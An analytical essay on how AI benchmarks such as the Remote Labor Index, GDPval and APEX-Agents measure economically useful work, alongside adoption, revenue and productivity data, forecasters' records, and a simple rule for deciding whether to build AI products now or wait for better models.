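*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring acceptable work outside software. Its 240 projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. A professional had already completed each project, usually for a client on the freelance platform Upwork. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

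Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

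The best automation rate on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. The table combines scores from the RLI leaderboard with the evaluators' published details of each set-up. The project counts are inferred from the percentages.

| System | Automation rate | Projects | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Manus's own agent, up to $30 a project |
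| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | Improved scaffold with a longer time limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | Codex CLI, up to $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | Claude Code, up to $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code, up to $150 |

Early reports, such as Import AI (2026), gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects equals 35 successes, so Fable 5 presumably succeeded on three of the remaining 22. The leaderboard had no newer model as of 23 July 2026, so the 15.8% predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

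Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for these scores. Allowing only for sampling error across 240 projects, the true rate would be roughly 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 1% to 5% for Manus. The rise is much too large to be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could be, since it is only five projects.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable. Two evaluators who each reject 97% of projects will agree on at least 94% of them, even if they never accept the same one. The agreement rate will become more informative as models succeed more often.

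The projects also represent only part of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to the client or waiting for results, and they required deliverables that evaluators could inspect in a web browser, which favours visual and audio work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. A fixed set of projects makes models easier to compare, but over time a growing share of it may be work that clients no longer pay people to do.

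### Better models, better scaffolds and bigger budgets

Better models explain only part of the rise, because the test conditions also improved. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the research team's own scaffolds had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software in the first round. By July, the agents had the 24-hour limit, professional software and critic described earlier, and a graphics processor when the project needed one.

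Some of these improvements seem to have had little effect. The team had already extended the time limit and installed more software when it tested Opus 4.5, which still completed only nine projects. But a stronger model might have made better use of the same software, so the set-up may still have mattered.

The best evidence for the models' contribution comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5. Both ran in Claude Code in the same round, and Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects, but with three times the budget. The Center for AI Safety set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more per token, and chose limits that agents would not reach on too many projects. The extra money therefore probably bought much less than three times as much work, though measuring its exact effect would require results for one model at several budgets. Much of this latest increase probably comes from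 the model, but it is harder to separate the model's contribution to earlier growth from that of other factors.

For a client, the budget matters in its own right. Trying the AI first saves money on average only if

*p* × (price of a professional) > (cost of the attempt) + (cost of checking it),

where *p* is the chance of acceptable work. At a success rate of 15.8% and an average price of $633, the left-hand side is $100, assuming the AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. An attempt that used its whole $150 would lose money before anyone had checked it. For the median project, at $200, the attempt and the check together would have to cost less than $32.

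A client who knows where AI does well can get much more out of it. In the first round, successes were concentrated in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. If an agent succeeds on half of a client's $200 audio jobs, each attempt is worth making as long as its total cost is below $100.

The benchmark has its own measure of savings, which Mazeika and colleagues call *autoflation*. It is

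1 − Σ min(*h*, *a*)/Σ *h*,

where *h* is the professional's price for a project and *a* is the cost of the cheapest AI that completes it, or infinity if none does. This formula is generous to AI, because failed attempts cost nothing. Suppose a client has five projects at $200 each, and an agent spends $50 on every one but succeeds only once. The formula gives a bill of $850, a saving of 15%. A client who also paid for the four failures would spend $1,050, or 5% more than with no AI.

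### What an automated judge would have reported

The choice of evaluator also affects how fast AI seems to improve. The AI judge described earlier matched the human evaluators on the four older models that the Center for AI Safety used to calibrate it, but its scores for newer models were two to three times too high.

| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
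| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge's scores showed a sixfold rise from the older models to Opus 4.8, while the human evaluators' scores showed a 2.5-fold rise. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. AI judges may therefore be adequate for deciding which of two models is better, but may exaggerate how fast models are improving. One plausible reason for the exaggeration is that newer models produce work that looks better at a glance.

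### Longer projects were not harder

A common measure of progress is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes people. This assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The assumption works reasonably well for coding, but the Center for AI Safety found that it fails on the Remote Labor Index, where AI success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken professionals longer.

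Whether AI can complete a project seems to depend more on the kind of work than on its length. AI could not do some projects that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a fast-moving game, but in minutes it could complete some pieces of digital art and code that would have taken a person hours. The three models in the comparison had only 15, 20 and 38 successes, so chance could hide a modest slope in either direction. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that AI will be able to do a week-long animation project once it can do a week of programming.

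### Office work

Two other benchmarks, GDPval (described earlier) and APEX-Agents, cover work that produces mostly text and office files. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each takes an expert about two hours, and an AI grader checks the results against a list of facts.

| Best published score | GDPval, wins or ties | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
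|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | not yet published | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Later in 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The first GDPval figure comes from Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the February scores come from Brand and Burnham, and the latest APEX-Agents score, as of late September, comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

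These benchmarks give conflicting evidence about whether progress is speeding up. After February, GDPval scores rose 11 points, compared with 26 in the months before, while Remote Labor Index scores rose almost 12 points after rising less than two. Scores often rise slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A benchmark's recent growth therefore depends partly on how high its score already was, and is weaker evidence about AI in general than it seems.

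The level depends even more on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.5 wins or ties 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval but produces acceptable work on only 6.3% of freelance projects. Brand and Burnham suggest that this gap arises because models are generally weak with images, video and sound, and because the freelance projects are longer. The finding about project length makes the second explanation less convincing.

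The GDPval score also counts ties in the model's favor, so parity is above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win or tie 57% of comparisons. A score of 84.9% is therefore well above parity by the graders' preferences, but it doesn't mean AI can do 85% of anyone's job.

The formula from the first section converts these scores into speed-ups, which are a closer measure of usefulness. With ties counted as successes, the speed-up is 1.3 times at the 2025 score and 1.9 at the February score, compared with the 2.4 already calculated for GPT-5.5. It grew substantially in less than a year, but review time still limits it to 3.7 times, so further gains on this benchmark are worth less and less to a user who checks everything.

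The APEX-Agents score rose fastest, but the two figures may not be comparable, because Mercor now uses version 1.1 of the benchmark. Brand and Burnham suspected that the original scaffold lowered models' scores by giving them 79 special tools, many of which only wrapped programming libraries the models already knew. If the new version has a better scaffold, the scaffold explains part of the gain. The margin of error is almost 5 points either way, so Sonnet 5.5 has no clear lead over Opus 5.5, which scored 73.5%.

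In February, Brand and Burnham cautioned that a high score on any of the three benchmarks would not mean that AI could automate a profession. Each task is a single request, the model cannot ask the client questions, and no task depends on an employer's wider policies or plans. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the information the task requires, while APEX-Agents more realistically includes duplicates and files from unrelated projects in its folders. About 5% of GDPval's tasks have also become easier over time. For example, one asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

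Brand and Burnham instead expect that as scores rise, people will spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking. Epoch later tested models on its own work, and none met its standard for employees, which supports this caution.

Newer benchmarks add little to the record of growth so far. On GDPx, a set of difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, the best model scored 12% in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, chose these fields because they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models earn a high return. The low score mainly shows that people can still write hard tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI model compares the deliverables. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 led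 Fable 5 by more than 100 points there. On a standard scale of this kind, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. These scores can show which model is better, but not whether a client would accept the work of either.

### How fast capability is growing

AI capability itself appears to be improving faster than before. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated from internal company data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check the estimate in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

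Models are probably improving faster on well-specified tasks than they are in overall usefulness, because these tasks are the easiest to train on and grade automatically. Epoch found that models were weakest when they had to infer what somebody wanted. If that weakness shrinks more slowly, the pace of capability progress could double while many users see a much smaller gain. But the faster progress could matter a great deal to people whose work is mostly well specified, such as programmers with good automatic tests.

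### Adoption and revenue

Use at work is widespread but often light. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the share is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, it exceeds 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. The Census figures count businesses, however many of their employees use AI, while Gallup's count employees.

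Neither figure measures benefit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes a little closer by asking companies whether AI has had any effect on their operating profit. The share reporting an effect was flat at 37%. This is weak evidence that usefulness has stalled, because the effect could have grown at companies that already reported one. Some benefits may also not raise profit, such as when a company passes its savings on to customers or its employees finish work earlier. The flat share is stronger evidence against the idea that better models quickly bring profits to companies that had none from AI before.

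Revenue has grown much faster than adoption. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annualised revenue, which projects a recent period over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that this was roughly unchanged from two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

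In September, many outlets had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Most of the difference between that and the lower figure is due to accounting. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that the higher number counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, one AI developer might record $100 and another $80 for the same use. Comparing or adding the two companies' revenues is therefore unreliable unless both figures follow the same rule.

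Revenue shows what customers pay, which can grow faster or slower than what they gain. At the software company that set out to double its output, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose twentyfold while pull requests roughly doubled. Revenue can also understate growth in usefulness, because it leaves out the benefit to people who use free products and because competition can lower prices while the product improves. Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI could reflect customers moving to a rival, so they aren't good evidence that AI in general has stopped becoming more useful.

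### Productivity statistics

National output is the broadest measure and has so far responded the least. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, and that the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. This growth comes from spending on AI and from the wealth of its investors, so it would appear even if using AI had not yet saved anyone any time. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

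Real gains could still be hard to see at this scale. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI daily each save a tenth of their working time, and nobody else saves any. That saves 1.6% of all working time. If they put half of it to productive use and the gain builds up over three years, it adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

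Official statistics also mismeasure how major new technologies affect productivity, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Such a technology usually requires companies to retrain staff and redesign how they work. The statistics count the hours spent on this as an input, but mostly don't count the new skills and procedures as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. Later it grows too fast, because the statistics count the extra output but not the earlier investment that produced it.

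For example, suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the work, so output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, although it is only 15% higher than before the redesign. Plotted over time, the dip and recovery look like a letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such investments related to computers and software would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

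Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) gives a historical reason to expect a delay between a new technology and its productivity gains. Power stations began supplying electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s. Older factories had one steam engine that drove every machine through long shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor gained little. Giving each machine its own motor helped more, because a company could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. That often required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that was still profitable.

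The fall from commits to releases in software looks like an early stage of the same process, in which companies speed up one step and leave the others as they were. But David's example is famous because the technology eventually succeeded, and similar delays must also have preceded disappointments. Companies can change a review procedure without waiting for a building to wear out, which suggests a shorter delay for AI. But two things could lengthen it. People have to check an agent's work, while nobody had to check each turn of an electric motor, and procedures designed around this year's agents may be out of date next year.

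Delay is a useful explanation only if evidence could count against it. If the need to reorganise is holding companies back, those that began early and spent heavily on reorganising should benefit first, and the share of companies reporting an effect on profit should then start to rise. One year without a rise is compatible with this explanation, but several more would be hard to attribute to delay if use kept growing and models kept improving.

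New companies and projects should also gain more, because they have fewer old procedures to replace. The company data in the previous section gives some support for this, since AI raised output more in recent repositories than in older ones. But old code is also harder for a model to understand, so the limits of the technology could explain the same result.

The J-curve explanation also requires companies to be making large investments that the statistics miss. If they spend 0.5% of all working time on reorganising around AI, the lost production can hide a gain of only about 0.5% of output. A survey of how much time companies spend on this would limit how large the hidden gain could be. The main rival explanation is that checking and correcting AI's work takes up most of the time it saves. In that case, reorganising would help much less than more reliable models or faster ways to check their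 work.

### What forecasters expected

Most people who forecast AI progress underestimated it. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

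Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in capability. Revenue is a closer measure of usefulness, though the result depends partly on how each company counts sales through partners. Neither question covered how many hours AI would save after subtracting the time spent checking its work, or how much of that work a client would accept. Someone who correctly predicted in early 2025 that AI would soon solve most of FrontierMath would still have been wrong, as of July 2026, to conclude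 that it would also complete most freelance projects.

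## Improving products now or waiting for better models

People who follow AI closely disagree about why models can solve most of FrontierMath but not most freelance projects. The reason matters to anyone building a product on a current model. If people aren't using what models can already do, a better product can help them right away. If the models lack something essential, or the next model will do the product's job without it, work on the product may be wasted.

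### Unused ability in current models

The *capability overhang* is the gap between what existing models can do and what people get from them. Mollick argues in *The Overhang* (2026) that this gap is very large. He wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were already good enough to transform large parts of the economy, and that with proper guidance they could reliably do weeks of human work.

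Mollick's examples come from his own projects. Astra turned Zork, a text adventure from 1977, into a 3D game. Fable 5.1 reconstructed the writer Umberto Eco's library from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues, without a floor plan. It placed about 5,000 books among 27,000 shelf slots and marked its confidence in each placement. When Mollick asked Astra for a trailer for his book, it made an animated film in 45 minutes using Blender, a complex 3D modelling program. He hadn't known that Astra could operate Blender, which suggests that even heavy users don't know everything these models can do. The projects used only a fraction of what his ChatGPT subscription allows, so cost probably isn't stopping other subscribers from trying something similar.

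People also find new uses for models they already have. *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, a newsletter from a Wall Street Journal columnist, describes how Claude Code users found a way to produce finished programs without human intervention. The newsletter's claim that these programs are bug-free is hard to believe, but the users did get more out of the system by changing how they used it.

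Epoch would have rejected or revised everything the same two models produced in its tests, but its results conflict with Mollick's less than they seem to. Epoch gave each model one attempt and no help, while Mollick chose projects he knew a lot about, noticed mistakes and asked for second versions, and had no client to satisfy. He admits that his results have plenty of flaws. The overhang is therefore probably large for experts who supervise a model closely, and smaller for a company that wants to hand over the work and use the output as is.

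Mollick has emphasised different causes at different times. In March 2026, he wrote in the subtitle of a *One Useful Thing* post that people often lack the tools for a job even when the AI is capable enough. In September he put more weight on what users bring, such as expertise, taste and initiative. By late November he blamed single-user products for much of the gap. All of these can be true, but product work won't fix them equally well. A better interface can make it easier to give a model the right files, but it can't give the user an accountant's ability to notice when a spreadsheet is wrong.

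Practice alone may not close the gap either. The software studies by Demirer and colleagues and by He and colleagues reach different conclusions about how much more people get from an existing model just by using it longer.

### Products and institutions

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, also think that the use of AI lags behind its abilities, but they expect the lag to last for decades. After models improve, companies still have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments may have to change laws.

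They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which was a clear milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because a general ability becomes useful in one field at a time. For example, code editors such as Cursor let programmers check AI-written code at several levels of detail, and other industries will need their own ways of checking. If ten equally large industries each raised their output by 20% using AI, but one year apart, total output would rise by about 2% of its original level each year for ten years, with no sudden jump, even if a single new model had made all the gains possible.

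An AI's usefulness also depends on what people allow it to do. A system might know enough to do a medical researcher's job, but it couldn't do the whole job unless society let it run large experiments on patients. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore reject the idea that a laboratory test could show whether a model outperforms people at most work. They are also very sceptical that agents will be "drop-in replacements" for employees, needing no careful evaluation or changes to how a company works.

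In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, which provided an early test of this view. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that such an announcement would have no implications for how businesses should plan. Since OpenAI's statement, business adoption has continued to rise gradually, and the company's revenue was roughly flat in the autumn. That fits their prediction, but three months is too short to judge much about a process that is supposed to take decades.

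Some products have arrived sooner than "decades" might suggest. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. By October 2026, the most popular app in Apple's App Store was Muse, a personal agent from Meta. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) reports that the app detected that his airline credit was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline to request an extension. But a consumer can install such an app in minutes, while a hospital or bank may need years to change its procedures.

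Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks slow adoption is mostly an excuse for what models can't do. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) borrows the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants often start contributing to a new country's economy immediately. An AI with the same abilities should be even easier to hire, because it could read a company's documents in minutes, and an employer that found a good one could copy it instead of taking a chance on another applicant.

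This is a good objection to blaming institutions for how little companies use AI today, since companies hire strangers all the time. But it doesn't show that the benefits would come quickly once companies did use AI. If a product is waiting for legal approval, adding ten programmers won't speed it up, whether they are human or AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar point about medicine in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. The researchers think many people stop at that observation, when they should next ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. On this view, institutional reform can be as important as product design.

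The November essay also predicts that capabilities will keep improving quickly and treats the automation of AI research by AI as a serious possibility. Kapoor and Narayanan had already conceded in 2025 that this could have some sudden effects. The newer essay describes a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When the researchers had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. These results fit Epoch's, but they bring the essay closer to Patel's position, because if models still fail at open-ended work, slow institutions explain only part of the delay.

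*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, but better. This goes a little too far, because a clinical trial has to wait for patients to respond however capable its organisers are. But many bottlenecks are human work, such as reviewing code or preparing a legal opinion. An AI that could be trusted with this work would remove much of the delay that Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

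### Drop-in remote workers

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts an AI that works like a remote worker. A company would give it accounts and tasks as it would a new hire, without building special software around it.

Aschenbrenner's forecast adds up three kinds of progress. According to the abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the computing power used for training grows roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms have the effect of another threefold increase, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. The third kind is "unhobbling", or removing limits that keep a model from using the abilities it has, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent. From these trends he concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

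Fitting a limited model into a business takes a lot of work. The argument implies that if a drop-in worker arrives before companies finish this work, they will have gained little from earlier models, and much of AI's value will arrive suddenly. Some of the work they put into building products on today's models will also have been unnecessary.

Aschenbrenner's case for better models is also partly a case for better products. Turning a chatbot into an agent takes a scaffold as well as training, and he counts the result as progress in AI. His dispute with Kapoor and Narayanan is mainly about whether that work can be done once for everybody or each industry needs its own version.

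Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker profile listing four of Aschenbrenner's other predictions that have come true: enormous spending on AI infrastructure, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. None of the four is the arrival of a drop-in worker. Aschenbrenner still expects rapid change, and says next year is the last in which anything in modern life will "still feel a little normal", according to the profile's description on ponder (*After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I*). He also has money at stake. His AI investment fund lost most of its value in July 2026 and soon made a new $400 million bet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*).

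The best evidence for his argument in 2026 comes from Mollick, who had spent a year predicting that people would have to manage agents carefully, deciding how to divide the work and organise the team. In October Mollick wrote that he had been wrong. Companies had built elaborate systems to feed models the right information, and then the models learned to look for it themselves. Newer models also planned better, so prompts that walked them through each step became less valuable. Now careful management by people was becoming less valuable too. OpenAI's agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages during the 88 hours they took to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People set the goals and changed the direction once, but the agents organised most of the work.

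This kind of problem suits this approach because the agents know what would count as a solution. Epoch's tests were closer to a trial of a drop-in worker, since Epoch set up each model much like a new employee. No model met Epoch's standard. So as models improve, users have less need to tell an agent how to do a job, but they still have to explain what they want and check whether they got it.

A model's work can still become acceptable quite suddenly once the model meets the last few requirements, and AI that automates AI research could speed up progress on all of them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil estimates about a 20% chance that rapid, self-reinforcing improvement produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo estimates more than 50%.

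### Learning on the job

Patel thinks a different missing ability, learning on the job, has held models back. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that employees are valuable mainly because they improve as they work. They pick up context, examine their own failures and learn what their employer likes. A model can use corrections within one session, but it loses them when the session ends. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played.

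Patel spent around a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast. He asked models to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays, all short tasks that involve only text, and rated their work five out of ten. He still hired a person to do the transcripts. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote those paragraphs himself, its suggestions became good, but when the session ended, it lost what it had learned about his style.

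The more often a job recurs, the more time people lose when a model forgets their corrections. Suppose an editor spends ten minutes on each draft correcting the same habits. If a colleague learns to avoid them after five drafts, the corrections take 50 minutes. With a model that never learns, they take nearly 17 hours over 100 drafts. A product can save much of that time by storing instructions such as "never start with a question". Stored instructions help less when the editor can recognise a good opening but can't explain what makes it good.

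Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He was responding to researchers at Anthropic, who thought existing methods could automate white-collar work within about five years even if progress stalled. His estimate applied to much weaker models than those Mollick describes, so it doesn't rule out a large overhang now.

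Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the difference between people and models is one of degree. He argued that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles the reinforcement learning used to train models. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but they are improving at both. He thought a little extra training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that companies just hadn't offered it as an easy feature. If he is right, companies could fix some apparent gaps in models' abilities by building better products.

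Partial versions of such learning existed by September 2026. In *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese report on a discussion that Patel hosted, 张 describes how Cursor tests its coding model every five hours and deploys the new version if it has improved. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, warned that this is harder to do separately for each customer or task. After several hundred small updates, a model tends to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes the model less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

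Revenue is another test of how useful current models are. In December 2025 Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but more useful only at the slower rate sceptics predicted. He expected AI companies to begin earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on learning from experience. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026, without models that learn as people do. Customers evidently find models very useful even without that ability. But Patel had compared AI revenue with the wages of the world's knowledge workers, which he puts at tens of trillions of dollars a year, still at least a hundred times as much.

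Patel has kept his view of current models. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, notes that GPT-6 can solve one of mathematics' most famous problems but "can't be my video editor". His team uses an agent for part of that work. An advertisement on the page for Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes how the agent opens the transcript of a rough cut and finds the exact moments that his notes refer to. An advertisement is weak evidence that the agent does this well, but the agent is a good example of product work that gets around a missing ability, because it does the well-defined part and leaves the editing to the editor.

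Progress in mathematics has changed Patel's forecast. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers who couldn't learn as children do would discover how to build an AI that could. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, contains many well-defined problems with measurable results, so models could advance it quickly despite their other weaknesses. He still believes that poor learning limits AI's usefulness, but expects AI to help remove that limit within a few years.

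### When to build and when to wait

A company deciding whether to build a product now doesn't have to settle the whole dispute. Suppose the product costs *K* to build and would earn *b* a month. A better model will arrive in *T* months and make a share *s* of the product unnecessary. Building now earns *bT* before the new model arrives. Waiting saves *sK*, because the company never has to build the part that the new model replaces. The company should build now if

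*bT* > *sK*.

With *b* at 10, *K* at 100 and *s* at 0.5, waiting saves 50. If the new model is six months away, building now earns 60 and is the better choice. If it is three months away, building now earns only 30, and the company should wait.

Late 2026 is closer to the three-month case. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 19, about two and a half months later. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But a new model counts for the rule only if it is better at the product's job and makes part of the product unnecessary. Many releases won't do either, so a company that treated every release as a reason to wait would wait too often.

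Dividing both sides of the rule by *b* makes it easier to apply, because *K*/*b* is the number of months the product takes to pay for itself. The company should build now if the next model is further away than *s* times this payback period.

| Share the next model makes unnecessary | Build now if the model is further away than (10-month payback) | Build now if the model is further away than (2-month payback) |
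|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 0.2 months |
| 25% | 2.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 1 month |
| 75% | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |

With a new model due in two and a half months, a product that takes ten months to pay for itself is worth building now only if the model will replace less than a quarter of it. One that pays for itself in two months is worth building even if the new model replaces all of it. When models are released this often, it therefore makes sense to keep building but to prefer small, cheap improvements over long integration projects.

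The share *s* also differs within a product. Detailed prompts and systems for managing an agent's context are more likely to become unnecessary than permissions, backups or access to a company's data. Suppose a company would spend 40 of the 100 on prompts and context, three-quarters of which the next model will replace, and 60 on permissions and data, 5% of which it will replace. If the two parts earn 4 and 6 a month, the company should wait to build the first, which would earn 10 in two and a half months but waste 30. It should build the second now, because that would earn 15 and waste 3. This works only if each part is useful without the other. A product with secure access to customer records but no working agent might earn nothing.

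A company following the rule won't wait forever, even though there will always be another model. Each wait makes the remaining product cheaper to build, so the next wait saves less. In the original example, with models three months apart, the first wait saves 50 and gives up 30 in earnings. The product then costs 50. Waiting for another model that replaces half of it would save only 25 and give up another 30, so the company should wait once and then build.

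Build time also matters, because a product that takes *d* months to finish earns only *b*(*T* − *d*) before the new model arrives. If it takes one month and the model is two and a half months away, the company earns 15 instead of 25. If it takes three months, the company earns nothing before the model arrives, although it can still change the design then.

Several things that the rule leaves out favour building. Customers who sign up now may stay after a better model arrives, while those who sign up with a rival may be hard to win back. A company also learns what its users want and where the AI fails. If these benefits are together worth *L*, the condition becomes

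*bT* + *L* > *sK*.

In the original example with a two-and-a-half-month wait, *L* would have to exceed 25. That is plausible for a company entering a new market, but less so for one improving an internal tool. What a company learns can also go out of date. Mollick's experience of organising agents became less useful once agents could organise themselves, but a collection of real tasks with examples of acceptable work would help to test any future model.

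Discounting, which gives less weight to money that comes later, makes little difference over such short periods. Waiting lets the company postpone spending the 50 it would need to spend anyway, but at a discount rate of 10% a year, a delay of two and a half months is worth about 1.

A sudden jump in ability matters more for products that take a long time to pay for themselves. Suppose a jump would make the product worthless, and that the monthly risk of one, if none has happened yet, stays constant over the 25 months from late November 2026 to the end of 2028. Erdil's 20% for the full period would then mean about a 9% chance of a jump during a ten-month payback period. At 50%, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, the chance would be about 24%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so his figure for the next ten months would be higher. A company that took his forecast seriously could still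 build tools that pay for themselves in two months, but should demand a much higher return from a project that needs several years.
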